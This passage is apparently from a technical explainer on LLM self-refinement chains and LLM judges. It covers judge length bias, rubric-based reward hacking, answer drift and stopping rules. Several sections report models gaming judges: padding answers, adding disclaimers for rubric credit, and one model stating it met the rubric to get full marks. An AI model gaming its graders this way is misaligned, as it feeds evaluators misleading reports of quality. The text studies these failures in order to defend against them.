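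No published study appears to have repeated the essay experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study with human ratings, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested literary translation in seven language pairs. Models refined their own translations for up to four rounds, with no judge deciding which versions to keep. The best method refined the text roughly a sentence at a time and typically changed a quarter or more of the words.

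Professional translators then rated the original and refined translations from four models, without knowing which was which. The table shows how much the scores changed when translations were refined with a simple request to improve them. All scales go up to 100.

| Model | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
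| Qwen3-235B | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Raters had a better overall impression of the refined translations for all four models, so newer models can improve their work over several rounds. But accuracy fell slightly for three of the four, including GPT-5.2, the newest. Refinement mostly improved how the translations read, much as GPT-4 polished the sentence about the rats without correcting it. When the models were asked to list errors before revising, overall impression improved less for every model.

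Translators directly compared DeepSeek-V3's original translations with the versions produced after four rounds of refinement. For fluency, they preferred the refined version in 77% of passages and the original in 2%. For accuracy, they preferred the refined version in 50% and the original in 16%. The rest were ties. These results favour refinement more than the ratings in the table do, but they cover only translations from English into German and Spanish. Nearly all of the advantage in accuracy came from Spanish. In German, translators preferred the refined version in 14 of the 27 passages where they had a preference.

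People didn't rate the intermediate versions, so the study can't show whether four rounds were too many. An automatic judge put GPT-5.2's gain at 1.3 points after one round, 2.3 after two, 1.8 after three and 2.0 after four. Quality seems to have levelled off by the second round, with no sign of the collapse seen in the rice advice. The source text limits what the refiner can add to a translation, whereas advice to farmers can grow indefinitely.

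## What gets added when the judge rewards coverage

When nothing limits the length of an answer, refiners tend to make it longer. Much of CoEvol's advice was to add details, and Claude's advice to rice farmers gained new analysis for ten rounds. Judges often approve such additions, partly because many prefer longer answers and partly because many score answers against lists of what an answer should include.

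### Judges that prefer longer answers

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour a longer answer when the extra text doesn't improve it. According to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), language models favour longer answers more than people do, and reward models favour them too. In spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) put the preference for longer responses at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human raters.

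Longer answers are sometimes better, so a fair test of length bias has to hold the content fixed. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A second test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with headings and bullet points.

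| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias is common but not universal. Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, but only by a net six pairs, which could be chance. The most biased judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which Refine-n-Judge names as both refiner and judge. Refine-n-Judge's prompt asks about conciseness, which may reduce the bias, whereas Soumik's prompt asked only for a verdict and reasons.

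Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. Two people who compared 30 of the formatted pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

All five judges did recognise real completeness, choosing the complete answer over a cut-off copy of it in at least 88% of cases.

Judges may also prefer extra information that is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

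### Criteria for what is present and what is absent

Many judges score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. An absence-based criterion rewards an answer for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for the score:

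$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by not having the fault. A rubric can also state the same requirement positively, as in "makes no unsupported medical claim". All the weights in their training data are positive.

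The following rubric for the watermelon question uses made-up weights. The useful addition is the earlier sentence about seeds collecting in the rectum, and the wrong addition is "They can only cause a blockage if you already have a bowel condition."

| Criterion | Weight | Original | With useful addition | With wrong addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the seeds normally pass undigested | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
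| Mentions that seeds can cause a blockage | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor about lasting constipation | 1 | No | No | No |
| Makes no unsupported medical claim | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.9** | **0.8** |

Even a judge that applies this rubric perfectly scores the wrong addition above the original, because mentioning a blockage adds three points and the unsupported claim subtracts only one. The sentence about summer fruit leaves the score at 0.6 because no criterion covers padding. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics tend to be lopsided in this way because it is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead or ramble.

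### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rather than answer rewriting, to study what optimising against rubrics does. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 new answers to each medical or scientific prompt. A judge scored them against the prompt's rubric, which the model never saw, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The training judge was either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three held-out judges, all frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

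Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the training judge has just started to credit. Every 25 training steps, they calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. This is a cautious estimate because a credit counts as rejected only if all three panel members reject it.

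| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge stayed close to its peak.

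A standard accuracy check might not have predicted such a large difference. On medical answers labelled by human experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 on a measure of agreement and the strong judge 80.2, about the same as the panel members. But those answers came from older models that hadn't trained against either judge and so hadn't learned to exploit the judges' errors.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

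- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** A criterion requires both the usual outcome and a rare complication, and the judge accepts an answer with only the first.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The answer says seeds can "cause trouble", and the judge counts this as mentioning a blockage.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The criterion asks about constipation, and the judge accepts a general remark about digestion.

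The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore reduces the number of errors but leaves the mix of types about the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose an early warning that needs no panel, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric $C$ in the model's prompt, have the model write answers $y$, and measure how likely the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

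$$G=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $G$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, $G$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. A hundred steps is about a fifth of a run, so the peak in $G$ is only a rough guide to when to stop.

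### When the rubric leaves things out

The more serious problem appeared with the strong judge in medicine, where the judge and the panel agreed well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it. **With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.**

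The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalization gap did not show this. It kept closing until the end of training because it measures progress towards the rubric, including the rubric's mistakes.

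The rubric weights are the likely explanation. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for absence-based ones. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

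Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but nobody trained a model on reweighted rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

The size of the decline also depends on how the judges assessed the answers. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They scored factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. Meeting more presence-based criteria was almost unrelated to the proportion of false claims, so the answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The extra errors still matter to a reader, but they don't mean the model had become less reliable about each fact.

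The effect was weaker on HealthBench. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of prompts with a clear winner, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why judges that didn't use them were less critical. No people took part in these comparisons.

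### What should carry over to rewriting

The rubric should add up points the same way in refinement, because the incorrect text added about watermelon earns the same score whether a model learned to write it or a refiner inserted it. The three kinds of judging error should also occur in refinement, as long as the judge uses a similar rubric.

The percentages and the number of steps before quality peaks shouldn't carry over to refinement chains, because reinforcement learning changes a model over hundreds of steps, while a refinement chain changes one answer over a few rounds. The self-internalization gap has no direct equivalent in a chain, since no model is learning. A developer could still measure the exploitation rate by taking the criteria that the judge newly credits in each round and calculating how many of them a held-out panel rejects.

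Refinement could also exploit a rubric much faster than training does. Before any training, the panel gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 0.75 on the medical rubrics when the model could read them and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubrics above 0.38. A refiner whose critic lists the missing criteria is much like the model that could read the rubric, so it might make most of the available gains, good and bad, in its first round.

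How much harm this does depends on the acceptance rule. Three of Refine-n-Judge's five criteria are accuracy, conciseness and relevance, so it should be less vulnerable than a rubric that gives coverage 90% of the weight.

### Keyword boilerplate and claims of compliance

An answer can sometimes earn credit for coverage just by including the right keywords. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another model that reviewed documents. Eventually the instructions required every explanation to open with boilerplate full of keywords the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model got no better at finding defects. This is one engineer's field report on small test sets, but the loop resembles a refinement chain in that it worked in rounds.

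Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a cruder version in reinforcement learning. They first trained a model on answers from a larger model that could read the rubrics, then trained it against a judge on science questions. For a derivation in statistical physics, the model's answer stated that it presented the full derivation and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it a perfect 1.0. An answer with actual formulas, from a differently trained model, got 0.648.

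By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for this kind of language. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims of compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Wang and colleagues suggest the habit may have started in the larger model's answers. That model had instructions to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have claimed compliance anyway. Reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit because the judge rewarded it. Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem, because the model in that run learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

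This origin matters for synthetic preference data because a refiner that can read the judge's criteria writes under similar conditions, and its answers become training examples.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The tests of the following remedies used reinforcement learning, best-of-n selection or grading alone, so their value in a refinement chain is uncertain.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut would always earn a reward. It scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep their scores comparable. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores from a stronger held-out judge, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

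| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard (%) | ResearchQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria from the rubric (dropout) reduced the late decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Without dropout, late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers scored 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

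Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together fixes this and improved the results further. But random dropping doesn't change the average balance between criteria that reward including something and criteria that reward leaving it out, so it can't make up for missing penalties.

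**Repairing the rubric** addresses that gap. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a bad answer that met every criterion. For example, an answer could name Paris as the capital of France, place France in Asia and still get full marks from a rubric that checked only the capital. Once a separate judge confirmed the fault, another model revised the rubric until the bad answer lost points. This could repeat for up to seven rounds.

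The repaired rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of benchmark pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. When a model listed possible faults without writing the bad answer, the figure was only 71.7%. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They were hardly longer than before, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

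The same experiments include AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with and without a statistical adjustment for length. ChasingTail is the best rival method.

| Rubrics used in training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| ChasingTail | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| Repaired rubrics | 39.6 | 33.6 |

Adjusting for length reverses the order of the two methods. ChasingTail's gain shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0 and the repaired rubrics' gain from 11.9 to 4.7, so more than half of each apparent improvement was associated with length. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show whether a particular addition was useful.

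**Requiring quoted support** makes the judge copy out the passage that meets each criterion. Wang and colleagues did this in their final evaluation and checked each quotation against the answer. Quoting should stop the judge from crediting content that is only implied or promised. The evidence is indirect, because the large fall in scores came from an instruction to ignore empty claims, and they didn't train a model against a judge that had to quote. A judge can also quote a false statement, so quoting does little to prevent incorrect additions.

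**Training the judge on causal attributes** aims to remove the bias itself. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a method called Crome. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute that affects quality, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model learns not to give credit for length or polish alone. For a score difference $d$, the loss on a tie is

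$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(d)+\ln\sigma(-d)\big]$$

which is lowest when $d$ is 0.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also beat an earlier method for making reward models robust on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant material. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and an ordinary reward model's choice in 22%, and the rest were ties. Crome's training pairs closely resemble single rounds of refinement, so it is a natural candidate for judging them. But the best-of-32 result doesn't show how accurate it would remain as answers are revised repeatedly.

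## How the answer drifts from the original

A refiner that rewrites the whole answer restates every claim in every round, and each restatement can change the claim. The table shows how the four main kinds of drift could affect the watermelon answer, "The seeds normally pass through your digestive system undigested."

| Kind of drift | Drifted version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts lost or changed | "The seeds normally dissolve in your stomach." | A true claim became false. |
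| Commitments altered | "The seeds always pass through your digestive system undigested." | "Normally" allows exceptions, but "always" doesn't. |
| Scope widened | The original, plus a paragraph on growing watermelons | The answer covers something nobody asked about. |
| Style pulled towards the refiner's | "Watermelon seeds typically traverse the gastrointestinal tract intact." | The claim is the same, but the wording is more formal. |

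Refinement is meant to cause some drift. If the original answer says that seeds dissolve in the stomach, the refiner should correct that. The refiner should also widen the scope when the answer leaves out something the reader needs, such as the rare risk of a blockage.

Staying close to a bad draft can do harm. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in earlier attempts bias later attempts, and that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, became gradually less accurate as it refined its own answers. A developer therefore can't judge whether drift is good or bad from its amount alone.

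### Facts disappear over many rounds

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, with each round starting from the previous output. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. By round 10, the story had changed to one in which a bus was fined. By round 100, it was about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

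To measure the loss, the researchers split each version into small claims and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each one against the original text. Facts survived much better through French than through Thai. When chains mixed several languages and models, fewer than 8% of the claims still matched the original by round 10.

In a second test, closer to refinement, models were told to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning. Facts still disappeared steadily, and more were lost when different models took turns. No judge had to approve each version, so the test shows what rewriting does without an acceptance rule.

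Lower temperature and stricter prompts both reduced the loss of facts in translation. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperatures near zero, factual accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at 1.0 it kept falling. Prompts that told the model to preserve the meaning entirely kept more facts. Both tests used only one 8-billion-parameter model and 30 articles.

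Larger models lose content too. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents, such as accounting ledgers and recipes, from 52 fields. After each edit, the model had to undo it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 edits, three leading models from early 2026 had lost an average of 25% of the content. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-4o retained only 15% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, retained 72%. The edits also restructured whole documents, which is probably harder than improving a short answer.

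About 80% of the total loss came from occasional, sudden failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100. Early scores were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.

### "May" becomes "does"

Rewriting can make an answer too confident even when its facts stay the same. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared how certain each rewrite and its source sounded. In a check with 129 people, its ratings matched the group's consensus better than the average participant's did.

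When paraphrasing, most models raised the certainty of a claim 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

In the radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first round, so stopping early would have prevented little of it.

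Lowering the temperature didn't help here. Certainty changed 9% to 20% more often when models always chose the most likely next word than when they sampled randomly. Mohamed and colleagues found the opposite for facts. The difference may arise because temperature adds random errors, while the preference for confident wording is systematic. Removing the randomness would then leave that preference in place, much as averaging repeated readings doesn't remove a judge's bias.

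Adding three instructions to the prompt, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The certainty instruction mostly balanced increases in certainty with decreases, so the average looked better than the individual sentences did.

### The refiner's style and a wider scope

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revisions of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions. The essays were about self-driving cars and were written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Experts had commented on each essay, and the students had then revised them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku received the same drafts and comments, along with one of five instructions, ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections.

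Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

The researchers also compared the essays' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, in roughly the same direction, to a region with no human essays.

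This is good evidence of a shared style but weaker evidence that the meaning changed, because embeddings also respond to wording. Individual examples show changes in meaning most clearly. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's reasoning by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps".

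A refiner may partly be replacing the draft with the answer it would have written without seeing the draft. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this by having five models answer questions again without seeing their first attempts. For all five, revised answers were closer to the average fresh answer than the first attempts were. People's revisions moved slightly the other way.

An answer's scope can widen even when the refiner is finding relevant material. In *GIER* (2025), a model refined its answers to questions about privacy policies over five rounds. In each round it selected more of the relevant sentences, but a steadily growing share of the sentences it selected were irrelevant. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with free-form answers. Early changes were often correct, but harmful changes dominated in later rounds as models over-edited or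 strayed from the question.

### Why comparing neighbouring versions isn't enough

A chain of rewrites may settle down or keep changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times, with each rewrite based only on the latest version. When the models always chose the most likely word, they usually ended up repeating a short cycle of sentences. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

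With random sampling, most chains kept producing new sentences. In a longer test with GPT-4o mini, chains produced an average of 104 to 163 distinct sentences over 500 rounds, depending on the source of the text. About 70% of chains produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds.

A cycle can preserve the original meaning or keep repeating a mistake, and new wording can be faithful, so neither pattern shows how far the meaning has moved. But the sampled chains show why comparing neighbouring versions can miss drift. Starting from the same five-word sentence about a prologue, Llama 3.1 8B ended with 36 words about background information, a solid foundation and events unfolding coherently. The last two versions differ mainly in synonyms, such as "starts" and "begins", so a judge comparing only those two would find almost no drift.

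The same thing can happen to a commitment:

- **Original:** "Swallowed seeds may, in rare cases, cause a blockage."
- **Round 1:** "Swallowed seeds can occasionally cause a blockage."
- **Round 2:** "Swallowed seeds can cause a blockage."
- **Round 3:** "Swallowed seeds cause blockages."

Each revision looks like a small improvement in concision, but the last version makes a much stronger claim than the first. If $D(a,b)$ is a distance between two versions, such as edit distance, then

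$$D(y_0,y_K)\le D(y_0,y_1)+D(y_1,y_2)+\dots+D(y_{K-1},y_K)$$

Suppose a check allows each round to change up to 100 characters of the answer. After five rounds, the answer could be 500 characters from the original without failing the check. It could also be much closer, because later edits can undo earlier ones.

A lost fact is even harder to detect. If the refiner drops a fact in round 1, neither version compared in round 2 contains it, so nothing looks missing. Comparing consecutive versions still helps catch the sudden, large failures that Laban and colleagues found, but only in the round where they happen.

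### A judge can see the original and still miss the change

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026) tested whether judges notice an altered commitment when other wording changes too. The study planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model rewrote everything except the altered sentence. Four judges saw the full original and decided whether each new version preserved its meaning, and the correct answer was always no.

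The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. For the last column, each judge assessed the same rewrites using a short checklist for changes in facts, qualifications, certainty, frequency, scope and causes.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Surrounding text rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
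| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages with valid verdicts in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised the rate of wrongful approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. The checklist then lowered it by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

The judges sometimes identified the change and approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage when the only change was from "often" to "always". After the rest was rewritten too, it approved the passage and described the same change as minor. With the checklist, it rejected the passage again, so the checklist may work partly by making the standard clearer.

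A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may contain changes besides the planted one, so the checklist may have led judges to reject some passages for those other changes. The study also didn't test the checklist on faithful full paraphrases, so it isn't clear how many good rewrites a developer would lose by using it.

These judges only had to check meaning. A judge in a refinement chain usually has to choose the better answer, so it should be even less likely to reject a confident, well-written version.

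### Comparing with the original and listing its claims

The simplest safeguard is to compare every new version with the original as well as with the current version. One judge can pick the better version, and a separate check can test for unwanted drift. Kaliutau's results suggest giving the separate check explicit criteria, since a general request to compare two texts may not be enough. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in scores from field-specific checks.

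Comparing each new version with the original also flags corrections that the developer wants. To avoid this, the developer can list the original's claims, with their qualifiers, before the first round and mark each one to keep, correct or remove. For the watermelon answer, the list would include "normally" as part of the claim to keep. After each round, the judge checks the new version for every listed claim. This misses claims that aren't on the list, including new ones, and a false claim marked "keep" will stay in the answer through every round. Kaliutau used the same general checklist for every passage, so the study supports a list of specific claims only indirectly.

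An entailment model, which estimates whether one text logically implies another, can automate part of this check. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested entailment on 373 small edits to Quebec statutes that changed their legal force, for example by replacing "must" with "may". It measured how far the edits lowered each method's score, as a share of the gap between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. The edits lowered the score from a two-way entailment check by 67% of that gap, compared with 37% for a language-model judge.

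The judge was also inconsistent, giving an average of 4.7 out of 10 when "must" became "may" but 8.0 when "may" became "must". If judges are similarly lenient about strengthened claims elsewhere, they will tend to miss the kind of drift that Belem and colleagues found most often.

Two-way entailment doesn't suit an extended answer, though, because the original can't imply useful new information. The developer needs to check only that the new version implies the original. On its own, that check lowered the score by 47% of the distance. It can catch lost or reversed claims, but it doesn't test whether the additions are true.

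### Allowing only additions

A stricter rule lets the refiner append text but never change existing text. A simple program can enforce this by checking that each new version begins with the exact text of the previous one, so the original wording stays intact through any number of rounds.

An additions-only rule may not preserve the original answer's meaning. An appended sentence such as "However, stomach acid dissolves most of them" contradicts the watermelon answer without altering a word of it. The rule also prevents the refiner from correcting mistakes and doesn't limit scope. None of the drift studies above tested an additions-only chain, so there is no direct evidence of how much it would help.

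### Checking new claims against a source

New claims need evidence from outside the answer. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, generated questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and stored the source passage with each one. They checked each answer's claims against its source, and separately scored the answer's quality without using the source.

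The two checks often disagreed. With the largest generating model, the source check rejected about 26% of the samples, and about a third of those had passed the quality check. A high quality score therefore doesn't guarantee that the source supports an answer.

On a separate benchmark of 3,507 replies, the best source check reached an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.18 for the quality check from the same judge. A score of 0.61 still means many mistakes. A source check also can't detect a fact the refiner left out, or reject a true but irrelevant sentence.

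### Limiting the size of the change

A cap on edit distance, one of the measures used to assess CLAIR, can stop a refiner from rewriting an answer that needs only a small correction. Models can also rewrite too much when they repair code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 successful repairs that had changed far more than necessary. Models often replaced the way data moved through a program or added defensive checks. Telling them to preserve the original code helped.

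The cap on changes should be measured from the original answer, because changes can still accumulate if only each round is limited. Even then, the cap can block a useful extension while allowing "often" to become "always", since that edit changes only a few characters.

Embedding similarity has much the same weakness. In Baral's test, scores from embedding-based measures fell by only 2% to 4% of the gap between the score for an identical sentence and the score for an unrelated one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a deployed check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose similarity fell below 0.60. The check flagged none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96.

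Some embeddings can tell reversals from faithful paraphrases. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But real reversals often change one word, while faithful paraphrases change many, so a fixed threshold tends to favour the reversal. Replacing embeddings with an entailment model didn't reliably solve this. The entailment model did well on one set of edits but performed close to chance on another set written separately, so a developer should test any such check on edits that weren't used to design it.

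## How to decide when to stop

Checks for drift can reject a bad revision, but a developer also has to decide when the refiner should stop revising. The table lists the main stopping rules, where $y_t$ is the version after round $t$, $s$ is the judge's score, $h$ is the score from a held-out judge or from people, and $D$ is a distance between two texts.

| Rule | What it needs | Stop when | How it fails |
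|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | A counter | $t=K$ | Answers need different numbers of rounds |
| First rejection | A comparison | The judge doesn't prefer $y_{t+1}$ to $y_t$ | Late verdicts are close to guesses |
| Score threshold | A score for each version | $s(y_t)\ge\tau$ | The judge's whole scale may be too generous or too harsh |
| Minimum gain | A score for each version | $s(y_{t+1})-s(y_t)<\delta$ | The right $\delta$ depends on the judge's bias |
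| Small change | The two texts | $D(y_t,y_{t+1})<\varepsilon$ | A bad answer can stop changing |
| Expected gain against cost | A forecast of the next gain and a price per round | $\beta\,E[s(y_{t+1})-s(y_t)]\le c$ | The forecast counts bias as gain |
| Held-out decline | A second judge or human ratings | $h(y_{t+1})<h(y_t)$ | Ratings are noisy and expensive |

### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to stop after $K$ rounds. This rule doesn't depend on a judge, so a biased judge can't prolong the revisions. But it gives every answer the same number of rounds, whether the answer was good to begin with or needs several corrections.

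Choosing $K$ requires evidence from similar answers. The crop scientists judged the rice advice best at round 3, but that was a single chain, so it would be a weak basis for setting a limit elsewhere.

A fixed limit is still a useful backstop because most of the other rules might never trigger, but it only helps if it is low enough that some chains reach it. Refine-n-Judge allows ten rounds, but its chart of the TULU data shows no chain with more than six answers, so the limit apparently never ended one.

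### First rejection by the judge

Refine-n-Judge normally ends a chain at the first rejection. Cayir and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by repeating comparisons between neighbouring versions ten times per pair, in random order. The judge had already approved the later version in each pair, so a consistent judge would keep choosing it.

When the judge compared the original with the first revision again, it repeated its earlier verdict 100% of the time. Agreement fell to 80% within the first four refinements, and was close to 50% for the comparison between the last accepted version and the revision that ended the chain. If the pipeline had repeated that last comparison, about half of the chains would have continued.

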